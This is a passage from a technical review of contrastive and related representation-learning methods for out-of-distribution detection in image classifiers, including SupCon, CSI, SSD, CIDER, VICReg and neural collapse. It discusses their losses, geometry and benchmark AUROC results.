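Copy $i$ is the anchor, copy $j$ is its positive, and the copies of all other images are its negatives. The product $u_i^{\top} u_j$ is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The sum runs over every copy except the anchor, and the temperature $\tau$ is a positive constant. This is a cross-entropy loss for identifying which of the other $2N - 1$ copies comes from the same image as the anchor. SimCLR is the best-known method that uses this loss. Momentum Contrast (MoCo) is similar but draws its negatives from a stored queue of earlier representations.

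The supervised contrastive loss (SupCon) treats every copy with the anchor's class label as a positive:

$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|} \sum_{p \in P(i)} \log \frac{e^{u_i^{\top} u_p / \tau}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{u_i^{\top} u_k / \tau}}$$

Here $P(i)$ is the set of those positives and $|P(i)|$ is its size. SupCon pulls photographs of two different dogs together, while the instance-level loss pushes them apart.

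*SSD* (Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal, 2021) averages over the positives before taking the logarithm, whereas the usual loss averages afterwards. Suppose an anchor has two positives at a cosine of 0.8 and one negative at 0.2, with $\tau = 0.1$. Both versions give a loss of 0.694. If one positive moves away to 0.2, the usual loss rises to 3.00, but the *SSD* version rises only to 0.696. The *SSD* loss is almost as low with one close positive as with two, so it does much less to pull a class into a single cluster.

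### What the temperature does

Take an anchor whose positive has a cosine of 0.8, and give it a single negative. The table shows the loss in nats.

| Temperature | Negative at 0.2 | Negative at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0025 | 0.313 |
| 0.5 | 0.263 | 0.598 |

At a temperature of 0.1, the distant negative produces almost no loss, while the close one produces over 100 times as much. At 0.5, the two losses are of similar size. If both negatives are in the same batch, the gradient pushes on each in proportion to $e^{\cos/\tau}$, so the push on the close negative is 148 times as strong as on the distant one at a temperature of 0.1, but only 2.7 times as strong at 0.5.

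A low temperature concentrates training on the hardest negatives, the copies most similar to the anchor. When the anchor is a photograph of a dog, the hardest negatives under the instance-level loss are mostly other dogs. SupCon treats other dogs as positives, so its hardest negatives are likely to be cats.

### Why telling instances apart might help

An encoder may be able to separate cats from dogs by ear shape alone, but to pick out one particular dog from a batch of hundreds of images, it also needs features such as coat pattern and posture. One of these extra features might distinguish a parrot from both cats and dogs.

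*Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Winkens, Bunel and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the effect of contrastive training with a toy problem. Each input has two coordinates, and the first alone separates the two classes. A network trained only on the labels ignored the second coordinate and detected unfamiliar points with an AUROC of 67%. With contrastive training, the network stayed sensitive to both coordinates and reached 100%.

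This guarantee does not hold for real images. The random alterations also determine what the encoder learns to ignore, because if the two copies of an image often differ in colour, colour is a poor clue for matching them. A feature that distinguishes training images from each other may not distinguish them from unfamiliar images.

The argument also applies much less well to SupCon, which rewards only the features that members of a class share. If SupCon helps, it may be because of how it arranges the representations. *No Shifted Augmentations* (2023) reports that the compactness and unevenness of the representations of familiar inputs are a main factor in detection, regardless of the quality of the features.

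### Adding instance contrast to a classifier

Winkens and colleagues trained a wide ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 for 1,000 epochs with the instance-level contrastive loss alone, then for 100 epochs with both that loss and an ordinary classification loss. They also used label smoothing, which sets the target for the correct class slightly below 100%. This removes the incentive to raise the correct logit without limit and tends to make examples of the same class cluster more tightly.

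Their score fits a separate Gaussian to each class, with its own covariance matrix $\Sigma_c$ instead of one shared by all classes. Written as a novelty score, without constants, it is

$$s(x) = \min_c \left[ (z - \mu_c)^{\top} \Sigma_c^{-1} (z - \mu_c) + \log \det \Sigma_c \right]$$

The second term allows for the fact that a widely scattered class has a lower density everywhere.

The table shows AUROC with each ingredient switched on and off. The arrow runs from the training set to the unfamiliar set.

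| Training | CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 → SVHN | CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 81.1% | 96.7% | 63.9% |
| With label smoothing | 90.8% | 99.2% | 74.1% |
| With contrast | 90.9% | 98.8% | 72.1% |
| With both | 92.9% | 99.5% | 78.3% |

Contrastive training adds 9.8 points on CIFAR-100 over the first row, but label smoothing adds 9.7 and takes almost no extra compute. With label smoothing already in use, a thousand epochs of contrastive training add 2.1 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.3 on house numbers. The gain is larger, at 4.2 points, when CIFAR-100 is the training set.

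The first row is also a weak baseline. Winkens and colleagues list plain softmax confidence at 86.4% on CIFAR-100 and 77.1% in the reverse direction. The full method is only 1.2 points above the second figure.

Contrastive training seems to need a large network. With a ResNet-50 of standard width, a third of the width used in the table, AUROC on CIFAR-100 fell from 92.9% to 89.8%. Detection was best at temperatures of 0.5 and 1, slightly worse at 0.1 and 2, and no better than chance at 0.01, so focusing very strongly on the hardest negatives does not help. At 0.01, the negative at a cosine of 0.7 would receive about $5 \times 10^{21}$ times the push of the one at 0.2, and nearly all the other images would have almost no effect on the loss.

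Winkens and colleagues introduced the confusion log probability, described earlier, to see which unfamiliar images became easier to detect. It is the logarithm of the average probability that classifiers trained on both sets of classes give to the familiar classes when shown unfamiliar images. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, leopards from CIFAR-100 score −1.93 (an average probability of 15%) and oak trees score −5.34 (0.5%), so CIFAR-100 contains both near-OOD and far-OOD classes. For images with values between −5 and 0, contrastive training raised AUROC by 18 points. The comparison appears to be with the network that also lacked label smoothing, so smoothing probably accounts for some of that gain.

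Most of the remaining mistakes are predictable. CIFAR-10 includes cars and trucks, and the network still accepted pickup trucks and buses as familiar. It also accepted a picture of cattle as a dog, ranking it as more familiar than almost every real CIFAR-10 test image.

### Using altered copies as negatives

The choice of alterations matters a great deal. *CSI* (Tack, Mo and colleagues, 2020) studied alterations, such as rotation, that earlier work on contrastive learning had avoided because they harmed classification. Its method, contrasting shifted instances, rotates each image by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees and treats the four versions as different images. The loss then pushes the representation of an upright horse away from that of the same horse upside down. A second loss trains the network to predict the rotation.

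On CIFAR-10, with one class at a time as the familiar data and the other nine as unfamiliar, plain SimCLR averaged an AUROC of 87.9%. Adding rotation as an ordinary augmentation, so that rotated copies counted as positives, lowered this to 76.5%. Using rotated copies as negatives and also training the network to predict the rotation gave 94.3%. With only the negatives, AUROC was 91.6%, and with only the prediction, it was 88.6%. The combined method did not improve the features for classification. A linear classifier was 90.5% accurate on SimCLR's features and 90.2% accurate on those of the combined method.

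The method uses rotated images as artificial unfamiliar inputs, so it depends on rotation making an image unusual. Rotation does this to a picture of a horse but not to a picture of fabric. When the training data were textures, detection was worse with rotated negatives than with plain SimCLR, and adding Gaussian noise produced better negatives. Tack and colleagues suggest choosing the alteration that plain SimCLR detects most easily, which requires no OOD data.

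Their novelty score combines two quantities. If $v(x)$ is the projection head's output before scaling to length one, then for the basic contrastive part

$$s(x) = -\lVert v(x) \rVert \, \max_m \cos\big(v(x), v(x_m)\big)$$

where $x_m$ runs over the training images. An image counts as familiar if it points in nearly the same direction as some training image and has a long vector. The length is an odd ingredient, because the loss depends only on cosines and would not change if every vector doubled in length. Familiar images do tend to have longer vectors after training, but this is an observation about trained networks and not something the loss enforces. The full score adds the rotation predictions and averages over rotations and random alterations. On the finished network it reached 94.3%, while the basic formula computed once per image reached 91.3%, so some of the method's advantage comes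 from extra computation at test time.

The rotation method's advantage over SimCLR is also smaller when the familiar data contain ten classes. Chen, Gui and Fan (2023), in *Cluster-aware Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Out-of-distribution Detection*, retrained both methods on unlabelled CIFAR-10. With CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data, SimCLR had an AUROC of 90.5% and the rotation method 91.4%. The rotation method scored higher on house numbers (99.7% versus 97.5%), but SimCLR scored higher on a set of scene photographs (97.3% versus 92.8%). They also proposed a substitute for labels, which groups the training images with $k$-means clustering and pulls members of the same cluster together. This method reached 91.2% on CIFAR-100, only 0.7 points above SimCLR.

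Tack and colleagues also ran versions with labels, including a direct comparison of SupCon with cross-entropy. All networks used softmax confidence as the score. ImageNet-30 is a thirty-class subset of ImageNet.

| Training | CIFAR-10 → SVHN | CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-30 → birds | ImageNet-30 → places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 88.6% | 85.8% | 88.0% | 90.5% |
| SupCon | 97.3% | 88.6% | 86.3% | 89.7% |
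| SupCon with rotated negatives | 96.5% | 90.5% | 93.4% | 92.5% |

SupCon is clearly better than cross-entropy at detecting unfamiliar inputs on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet-30 it is worse on five of the eight unfamiliar sets, even though it classifies more accurately (96.9% against 94.3%). The ImageNet-30 figures come from one run each, and most of the five deficits are about a point or less, so they show little more than that SupCon did not help. Using rotated images as negatives gave better detection than both SupCon and cross-entropy on all eight sets.

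### Distances for contrastive representations

Sehwag and colleagues asked how much of this is possible without labels. Their method, SSD, trains with the instance-level loss, divides the training representations into clusters with $k$-means, and scores an input by its Mahalanobis distance to the closest cluster. They report that SSD performs about as well as detectors trained with labels, and sometimes better.

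They chose Mahalanobis distance because it rescales each direction in the representation space according to how much the training data varies along it. To compare directions, they split the space into the principal directions of the CIFAR-10 training data and measured how well each one alone separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100. The directions with the most variance separated the two datasets worst, yet they dominate Euclidean distance. With Euclidean distance, an unusual shift of 3 along a low-variance direction is hard to detect when deviations of around 10 are ordinary along another.

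An extended version, SSD+, replaces the instance-level loss with SupCon. At test time it still uses $k$-means clusters rather than the labelled classes, because Sehwag and colleagues found that this worked better. Another extension assumes that engineers have one to five examples of each unfamiliar class. It subtracts an input's distance to those examples from its distance to the training data. These examples are too few to determine a covariance matrix with thousands of dimensions, so the method generates altered copies of them and uses an estimator designed for small samples.

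KNN+ combines SupCon with nearest-neighbour distance and gave Sun and colleagues their lowest error rates on CIFAR-10. Its score is similar to that of Tack and colleagues because, for vectors of length one, the squared distance between $u$ and $v$ is $2 - 2u^{\top}v$, so the nearest neighbour by distance is also the nearest by cosine. The remaining differences are that Sun and colleagues use a more distant neighbour instead of the nearest, discard the vector length that Tack and colleagues multiply by, and measure distances on the encoder's output, before any projection head.

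### Training with real outliers

Tack and colleagues use rotated images as negatives in their contrastive loss. They found that adding real images from outside the training distribution made detection worse. They explain that the loss then also forces the network to tell these outliers apart from each other, which does not help detection.

Seifi, Chumerin and colleagues (2023), in *OOD Aware Supervised Contrastive Learning*, avoid this by giving outliers only a push. For an outlier with projected vector $u_o$, the added loss is

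$$\log \sum_{j} e^{u_o^{\top} u_j / \tau}$$

where $j$ runs over the familiar copies in the batch. The term is small when the outlier points away from all of them, and it ignores how outliers lie relative to each other. The method also learns one prototype vector per class, pulls familiar representations towards the prototype of their class, and pushes outliers away from every prototype. At test time the score is the similarity to the closest prototype. *Understanding Normalization in Contrastive Representation Learning and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) brings outliers into SimCLR by another route, through the length of their representations.

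When no outliers are available, Seifi and colleagues make artificial ones by mixing the representation of a familiar input with the most similar representation from another class. They reason that a network trained on pedestrians and vehicles will probably place a motorcyclist between them.

The table gives AUROC for networks trained on CIFAR-10. The average covers ten unfamiliar datasets. Energy fine-tuning is an existing method that trains a classifier to give outliers higher energy than familiar inputs.

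| Training | Average | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 95.7% | 91.9% |
| Cross-entropy, energy fine-tuning with real outliers | 96.8% | 93.0% |
| SupCon with prototypes, no outliers | 97.2% | 92.3% |
| SupCon with prototypes, artificial outliers | 97.2% | 93.2% |
| SupCon with prototypes, real outliers | 97.6% | 93.3% |

Most of the average gain comes from SupCon with prototypes. Without outliers, it cut the share of unfamiliar images wrongly accepted from 23.0% to 14.5%, and adding real outliers cut it to 12.0%. On the near-OOD set, Seifi and colleagues gained only 0.3 points over energy fine-tuning of an ordinary classifier. Artificial outliers did nearly as well as real ones on this set, which fits the idea that near-OOD inputs fall between classes.

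### One encoder, three losses, two scores

These experiments differ in network, length of training and score, so comparing them reveals little about the effect of the losses. Keshtmand, Santos-Rodriguez and Lawry ran a more controlled test in *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection*. They trained a ResNet-50 for 300 epochs with cross-entropy, MoCo's instance-level loss or SupCon, and averaged the results over eight repeats. They scored every network with kernel density estimation, which ignores labels, and with Mahalanobis distance, using a separate covariance for each class.

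| Training set → unfamiliar set | Score | Cross-entropy | Instance contrast | SupCon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | Kernel density | 95.0% | 57.4% | 96.2% |
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | Mahalanobis | 89.1% | 90.8% | 95.0% |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | Kernel density | 88.3% | 57.6% | 88.2% |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | Mahalanobis | 87.5% | 78.4% | 90.2% |
| CIFAR-100 → SVHN | Kernel density | 85.3% | 56.7% | 82.8% |
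| CIFAR-100 → SVHN | Mahalanobis | 85.8% | 82.8% | 81.8% |

The choice of score can reverse the ranking of the losses. With CIFAR-10 as the training set and house numbers as the unfamiliar inputs, instance contrast is close to chance under kernel density but beats cross-entropy under Mahalanobis distance. Across the paper's 16 dataset pairs, some of them greyscale, SupCon beats cross-entropy on 14 under Mahalanobis distance but on only five under kernel density, with one tie.

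Using the same score for every network can also exaggerate the gain from contrastive training. Under Mahalanobis distance, SupCon leads cross-entropy by 5.9 points when house numbers are the unfamiliar data. But cross-entropy does better with kernel density than with Mahalanobis distance, and when each network uses its better score, the lead shrinks to 1.2 points. When CIFAR-100 is the unfamiliar data, the lead shrinks from 2.7 points to 1.9. When CIFAR-100 is the training set and house numbers are unfamiliar, cross-entropy beats both contrastive losses under either score. House numbers are far-OOD in that test, so contrastive training does not reliably help even when the unfamiliar data are very different from the training data.

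Instance contrast is the most sensitive to how closely unfamiliar images resemble the training data. Its detection score under Mahalanobis distance falls from 90.8% on house numbers to 78.4% on CIFAR-100, nine points below cross-entropy. Keshtmand and colleagues attribute this to poor separation between classes. They fitted one Gaussian to all the CIFAR-10 representations and one to each class, then summed the KL divergences between the overall Gaussian and the class Gaussians. The total was 44 for instance contrast and 194 for SupCon, so each class is much closer to the overall distribution under instance contrast. They also found that unfamiliar images tend to fall in the classes closest to the overall distribution.

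But Chen and colleagues' SimCLR network reached 90.5% on the same pair of datasets without labels, 12 points above this result, so instance contrast does not always fail near the training data. The networks in the controlled test trained for fewer epochs and at a temperature of 0.07, well below the range that worked best for Winkens and colleagues. Their output vectors also had length one, so the score could not use vector length. Nobody has separated the effects of these differences.

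### High-variance directions

Keshtmand and colleagues attribute the reversal between scores to the number of directions in which the representations vary. They measured this with spectral decay, which is the KL divergence of the uniform distribution from the singular values of the training representations, scaled to sum to one. Each singular value measures the spread along one principal direction. Two directions with equal shares of the total give a spectral decay of 0, and shares of 90% and 10% give 0.51 nats. A low value means that the representations vary substantially in many directions.

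Instance contrast had the lowest value on every training set, as one would expect if telling images apart takes many features. SupCon also had a lower value than cross-entropy on every set except CIFAR-100.

Kernel density estimation uses the same width in every direction. When familiar representations scatter widely in many directions unrelated to class, a familiar test image is often far from its neighbours, and an unfamiliar one is hardly further away. Mahalanobis distance gives less weight to directions in which a class varies widely, so a small shift is easier to detect in a direction where the class varies little. Directions unrelated to class can therefore hurt kernel density estimation but help Mahalanobis distance. This agrees with Sehwag and colleagues' direction-by-direction measurements, though the kernel width could also explain part of the gap between the two scores.

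Detection improves when Mahalanobis distance replaces kernel density, and Keshtmand and colleagues credit the class labels that Mahalanobis distance uses. Their experiment cannot confirm this, because the change also introduces rescaling. SSD rescales without labels and still detects well, which suggests that rescaling accounts for much of the improvement.

They also conclude that many directions of variation are important for detection, since SupCon beat cross-entropy under Mahalanobis distance on every training set where its spectral decay was lower. The evidence for this is weaker, because SupCon also beat cross-entropy on three of the five unfamiliar sets when trained on CIFAR-100, where its decay was higher. Instance contrast had the most directions but was the worst of the three methods at distinguishing CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10.

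## What do penalties on the spread of representations add?

SupCon tightens and separates classes only as a by-product of comparing pairs of images. Some other methods penalise the spread of representations directly in the loss. On CIFAR-100, these methods have lowered the error rate on far-OOD images, sometimes by a lot, but they have helped much less with near-OOD images and may even make them harder to detect.

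### Three quantities called variance

Papers on these methods use "variance" for three different things, and the penalties push them in different directions.

| Quantity | What changes it |
|---|---|
| Spread of one input's random representation | The VIB rate pulls it towards the spread of the marginal, which usually means raising it. The classification loss lowers it. |
| Spread of a class's examples around their centre | SupCon and compactness losses lower it. |
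| Spread of each dimension over a batch of inputs | The variance term of VICReg, described below, raises it up to a target. |

In an ordinary network, each input has a single fixed representation, so the spread in the top row is zero. The other two are related because the variance of a dimension over all inputs is the average variance within classes plus the variance of the class means. If half the images are cats at 1 and half are dogs at −1, the variance over the batch is 1 even though neither class has any spread. A network can therefore have tight classes and a large spread over the batch. If representations are random, the encoder's noise also adds to the spread over the batch.

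### Compactness and dispersion in CIDER

In *How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Ming, Sun and colleagues (2022) proposed CIDER, which trains for tight classes and wide gaps between them. As in SupCon, a projection head follows the encoder and outputs vectors of length one. Each class $c$ has a prototype $\mu_c$, also of length one, which marks its centre.

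The compactness loss for $N$ images is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{comp}} = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{e^{u_i^{\top} \mu_{y_i} / \tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{u_i^{\top} \mu_j / \tau}}$$

where $u_i$ is the representation of image $i$, $y_i$ is its class, $C$ is the number of classes and $\tau$ is the temperature. This is the ordinary cross-entropy loss with cosine similarities to the prototypes as logits. It follows from modelling each class as a von Mises–Fisher distribution, the equivalent of a round Gaussian for directions.

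Despite its name, the loss does little to pull an image closer to its own prototype once that prototype is clearly the nearest. For example, with two prototypes at right angles and a temperature of 0.1, the value used in CIDER, an image 40° from its own prototype, in the direction of the other, has a loss of 0.26. At 20° the loss is only 0.003, so moving closer would barely reduce it.

The dispersion loss pushes the prototypes apart:

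$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dis}} = \frac{1}{C} \sum_{c} \log \left( \sum_{k \neq c} \frac{e^{\mu_c^{\top} \mu_k / \tau}}{C-1} \right)$$

The exponential gives most weight to the closest prototypes, as it does to hard negatives in SupCon, so the loss acts mainly on similar classes, such as cats and dogs. CIDER minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{dis}} + 2\mathcal{L}_{\text{comp}}$.

Recomputing each class mean from the whole training set at every step would be slow, so CIDER uses a moving average. Each new representation $u$ of class $c$ shifts the prototype slightly:

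$$\mu_c \leftarrow \frac{\alpha \mu_c + (1-\alpha) u}{\lVert \alpha \mu_c + (1-\alpha) u \rVert}$$

If $u$ is perpendicular to the prototype, the prototype turns by 3° when $\alpha = 0.95$ and by 45° when $\alpha = 0.5$. The algorithm updates the prototypes before computing the losses, so the dispersion loss presumably affects the encoder through the new representations mixed into the prototypes. On CIFAR-10, learning the prototypes by gradient descent instead raised the average FPR95 by about 5 points.

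### How far apart can the classes be?

Geometry limits how much dispersion is possible. The squared length of the sum of all prototypes cannot be negative:

$$\Big\lVert \sum_{i=1}^{C} \mu_i \Big\rVert^2 = C + \sum_{i \neq j} \mu_i^{\top} \mu_j \geq 0$$

There are $C(C-1)$ terms in the last sum, so the average cosine between prototypes is at least $-1/(C-1)$. If the prototypes are equally spaced, the largest possible angle between them is

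$$\theta_{\max} = \arccos\left( -\frac{1}{C-1} \right)$$

When $C$ classes are spaced equally and as far apart as possible, the angle between any two is 180° for two classes, 120° for three, 96.4° for 10 and 90.6° for 100. This arrangement is a simplex, the generalisation of an equilateral triangle, and it needs at least $C-1$ dimensions. CIDER's 128 dimensions are therefore enough for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, but not for the thousand classes of ImageNet.

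Ming and colleagues measured the angles on CIFAR-10 test images. In the table, "separation" is how much further unfamiliar images lie from their closest prototype than familiar ones do, averaged over five OOD datasets.

| Training | Between class prototypes | From an image to its own prototype | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 67.2° | 24.5° | 12.0° |
| SupCon | 75.5° | 22.1° | 29.9° |
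| CIDER | 87.5° | 21.4° | 42.5° |

Compared with SupCon, CIDER moves the classes 12° further apart but tightens them by less than 1°. The small tightening is expected because the compactness loss acts weakly at small angles.

The wider separation did not improve detection on CIFAR-10. Ming and colleagues report an average AUROC of 97.3% for CIDER, compared with 97.2% for KNN+ and 97.4% for SSD+, which both use SupCon. The test sets were almost the same as those used to measure the angles. AUROC depends only on how much the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images overlap, and with SupCon they already overlapped little.

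### The test on CIFAR-100

CIFAR-100 leaves more room for improvement. The main comparison used a ResNet-34 and five unfamiliar datasets: house numbers (SVHN), photographs of places (Places365), textures, and two sets of scene images (LSUN and iSUN).

| Method | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC | AUROC on Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 83.1% | 75.3% | 74.2% |
| Cross-entropy plus SimCLR | 59.6% | 84.2% | 71.5% |
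| SSD+ | 67.2% | 85.9% | 79.9% |
| KNN+ | 60.2% | 86.1% | 77.6% |
| CIDER | 46.9% | 87.7% | 73.4% |

CIDER's FPR95 is 13.3 points lower than KNN+'s, but its AUROC is only 1.5 points higher. About half of the FPR95 gain comes from LSUN, where the rate is 49.0% for KNN+ and 16.2% for CIDER. On Places365, CIDER has a lower AUROC than SSD+, KNN+ and even plain softmax confidence.

An ablation shows what dispersion contributes. These figures are AUROC.

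| Loss | LSUN | SVHN | Textures | iSUN | Places365 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compactness only | 85.8% | 91.3% | 87.2% | 84.5% | 79.6% | 85.7% |
| Compactness and dispersion | 96.3% | 95.2% | 90.4% | 83.0% | 73.4% | 87.7% |

Adding the dispersion loss to the compactness loss raises average detection by 2 points, and Ming and colleagues conclude that dispersion is key to strong detection. However, the gain depends entirely on the LSUN dataset. Without LSUN, the average is 85.7% with compactness alone and 85.5% with both losses. Dispersion improved detection on house numbers and textures but reduced it by about as much on Places365.

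Three repeated runs suggest that the FPR95 gain is real, as CIDER averaged 46.5% with a standard deviation of 2.0 points. The AUROC gain of 1.5 points is less certain, with a standard deviation of 1.0. The size of the drop on Places365 is also uncertain, because the standard deviation there was 3.9 points. The reported result uses $\alpha = 0.5$, the value that did best on the same five test sets, so it somewhat favours CIDER.

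The gain does not depend on one novelty score. With Mahalanobis distance as the score, average FPR95 was 44.4% for CIDER and 67.2% for SupCon. CIDER also beat SupCon on all four OOD datasets when Ming and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks on 100 ImageNet classes.

### Do unfamiliar inputs fall between clusters?

The argument for dispersion is that unfamiliar inputs lie between the clusters of known classes. A fox looks somewhat like a cat and somewhat like a dog, so an encoder might place it between the two. If the cat and dog prototypes are 75.5° apart, a fox halfway between them is 37.8° from each. Moving the prototypes 87.5° apart increases that angle to 43.8°, which makes the fox easier to tell from a cat that lies 21° from the cat prototype.

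However, the measured angles do not fit this picture well. Adding CIDER's average separation of 42.5° to the roughly 21° between a familiar image and its prototype puts the average unfamiliar image about 60° from the closest class. That is too far for a point midway between two typical classes, but about right for the midpoint of four or five classes at right angles to one another, or for an image that points partly in a direction no class uses.

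Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023), in *NECO*, offer evidence for unused directions. They trained a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 with ordinary classification training and tracked the angle between each class mean and the mean of the unfamiliar images. As training went on, these means moved towards right angles. Their confidence score is the share of a representation's length that lies in the main directions of the training data:

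$$\text{NECO}(x) = \frac{\lVert P z \rVert}{\lVert z \rVert}$$

Here $P$ projects $z$ onto the leading principal directions. If $z = (3, 4)$ and only the first direction is leading, the score is 0.6. A low score indicates an unfamiliar input. The finding is about the average of all unfamiliar images, so it does not show that each image is at right angles to every class.

Inputs in unused directions are already 90° from each prototype, so dispersing the prototypes does little to help detect them. Dispersion also doesn't help detect an input that the encoder places inside a known cluster. For example, the network of Winkens and colleagues failed to flag pickup trucks as unfamiliar. If the encoder places pickups among the CIFAR-10 trucks, moving the truck prototype away from the car prototype probably moves the pickups with it.

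Dispersion is most useful for inputs that fall between classes and stay there as the classes move apart. The loss doesn't guarantee that they will stay there, because it is computed only on images from the training classes. For example, an encoder trained on cats and dogs could move foxes into one of the two clusters as it widens the gap between them.

### Keeping every dimension in use

CIDER relies on labels to spread out its representations. *VICReg* (Bardes, Ponce and LeCun, 2021) keeps representations spread out without labels or negative pairs, though it was designed for general feature learning rather than OOD detection. Like SimCLR, it pulls two altered copies of each image together, here by minimising the squared distance between their representations. This invariance term alone allows complete feature collapse, because a network that returns the same vector for every image has a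 loss of zero.

The variance term rules this solution out. For a batch of representations with $d$ dimensions, it is

$$v = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{j=1}^{d} \max\big(0, \; \gamma - S_j\big), \qquad S_j = \sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(z_j) + \epsilon}$$

$S_j$ is essentially the standard deviation of dimension $j$ over the batch, with a constant $\epsilon$ of 0.0001 for numerical stability. The term penalises a dimension only when $S_j$ is below the target $\gamma$, which is 1. A dimension with a standard deviation of 0.4 adds about 0.6 to the sum, and one with a standard deviation above 1 adds nothing.

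A network could still satisfy the variance term by copying one feature into every dimension. The covariance term penalises this:

$$c = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{i \neq j} C_{ij}^2$$

where $C_{ij}$ is the covariance of dimensions $i$ and $j$ over the batch. Two identical dimensions with variance 1 give a penalty of 1, while two uncorrelated dimensions give 0. With both terms, the network has to use many dimensions, each carrying something that the others do not predict linearly.

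Bardes and colleagues call it crucial to use the standard deviation instead of the variance. Near collapse, the gradient of the variance shrinks along with the representations, so the term stops pushing them apart. Dizayee (2026), in *The Standard Deviation in VICReg Buys a Safety Margin*, tested this on CIFAR-10 by changing only that part of the loss. At the default weight of 1 for the variance term, both versions reached about 89.5% accuracy. As the weight decreased, the variance version collapsed at 0.35, while the standard-deviation version still trained at 0.01 and collapsed at 0.003. The standard deviation is much safer at low weights but not essential at the default one. Dizayee did not test OOD detection.

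These terms prevent collapse, but they do not by themselves separate classes. Suppose a batch has two cats at $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$ and two dogs at $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$. Both dimensions have enough spread and their covariance is zero, so both penalties are zero. Yet both classes have their mean at the origin, and no straight line separates them. A linear classifier trained on VICReg's features was 73.2% accurate on ImageNet, so those features do separate classes well. That separation must come from something else, such as the invariance term and the structure of the network.

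*Radial-VCReg* (Kuang, Dagade and colleagues, 2026) uses an X-shaped distribution to show that the variance and covariance terms cannot turn every distribution into a Gaussian. It adds a term that matches the lengths of the representations to those of a high-dimensional Gaussian. With 512 output dimensions, this raised classification accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 64.2% to 66.0%. The paper does not test out-of-distribution detection, but a novelty score that assumes Gaussian representations would need more than the right variances and covariances.

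The two terms also do not measure how the network represents unfamiliar inputs, because a training batch contains only familiar ones. A photograph of a parrot can still have the same representation as a training image of a cat, even if the representations of the training images are well spread out. The hope is that a network forced to keep many features will happen to keep one that distinguishes the parrot from the cat.

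### Do tight classes help or hurt?

VICReg's variance and covariance terms conflict with collapsing each class to a single point. If every image's representation equals its class mean, the representations of $C$ classes vary in at most $C-1$ dimensions. With ten classes, a 128-dimensional representation would vary in at most nine directions, so it could not have both enough spread in every dimension and no correlation between dimensions. To satisfy both terms, training has to leave some variation within the classes.

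Researchers disagree about whether variation within a class helps detection. If a class has a standard deviation of 1 in some direction and an unfamiliar input lies 3 from its centre, the squared Mahalanobis distance is 9. If training halves the spread of the class and the unfamiliar input stays where it is, the squared distance rises to 36. If training instead halves the scale of the whole direction, the unfamiliar input moves to 1.5 from the centre and the squared distance stays at 9. If the encoder discards the direction, it can't be used to distinguish the input from the class. Tight classes therefore help only if unfamiliar inputs do not move towards the centre along with familiar ones.

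Most of the evidence comes from research on neural collapse, which Papyan and colleagues described in 2020. When training continues after the network classifies every training example correctly, the representations of each class's examples converge on their class mean. The class means, measured from the overall mean, approach equal lengths and equal angles, forming the same simplex that limits CIDER. The last layer's weights line up with these means, and the classifier comes to pick the class with the nearest mean. Neural collapse concerns training examples within each class, while feature collapse also covers unfamiliar inputs that become indistinguishable from familiar ones.

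A common measure of neural collapse compares the covariance within classes, $\Sigma_W$, with the covariance of the class means, $\Sigma_B$:

$$\text{NC1} = \frac{1}{C} \operatorname{Tr}\big( \Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger} \big)$$

The dagger marks a generalised inverse, which is necessary because the class means span too few dimensions for $\Sigma_B$ to have an ordinary inverse. Lower values mean tighter classes relative to the gaps between them.

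*Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) compares the layers of a ResNet-18 trained on 100 ImageNet classes. Layers with a lower NC1 had lower OOD detection error but higher transfer error, meaning their features were worse for learning to classify new datasets. In a small vision transformer, the projection head had an NC1 of 2.7 and an average transfer error of 63.5%, while the encoder had an NC1 of 5.8 and an average transfer error of 52.6%.

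This pattern suggests that both sides of the dispute are partly right. A collapsed layer loses features that would tell one new class from another, but it may still show that an input belongs to none of the known classes. However, the evidence is a correlation across layers, and deeper layers differ from earlier ones in other ways besides having tighter classes. Even with tight classes, the projection head of the small transformer had an average detection error of 83.2%.

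Two papers from 2026 argue that collapse does harm detection. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) argues that it makes detectors miss simple unfamiliar inputs, and proposes treating the main directions of the representation separately from the rest. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) describes an especially severe loss of dimensions in networks trained on a single domain. Researchers also disagree about what a 2023 study by Haas and colleagues found. *Beyond the Class Subspace* cites it as finding that representations close to neural collapse harm detection, while Ben Ammar and colleagues cite it as finding that collapsed networks detect better.

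Other researchers treat collapse as a property of trained networks and use it to design detection scores. *MahaVar* (2026) uses the variance of an input's distances to all the class means, which is different from the variances discussed earlier. In a collapsed network, a familiar image is very close to one mean and about equally far from the rest, so its distances vary a lot. An unfamiliar image whose representation lies in a direction the classes don't use is about equally far from every mean, so its distances hardly vary. Full collapse takes very long training, but the paper notes that the same tendencies appear earlier.

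### Several prototypes per class

Giving each class several centres, or prototypes, can keep classes tight without erasing all their internal differences. If photographs of dogs fall into two groups, faces and whole bodies, a single prototype pulls both towards a point between them. With two prototypes, each group can be tight and still remain distinct from the other.

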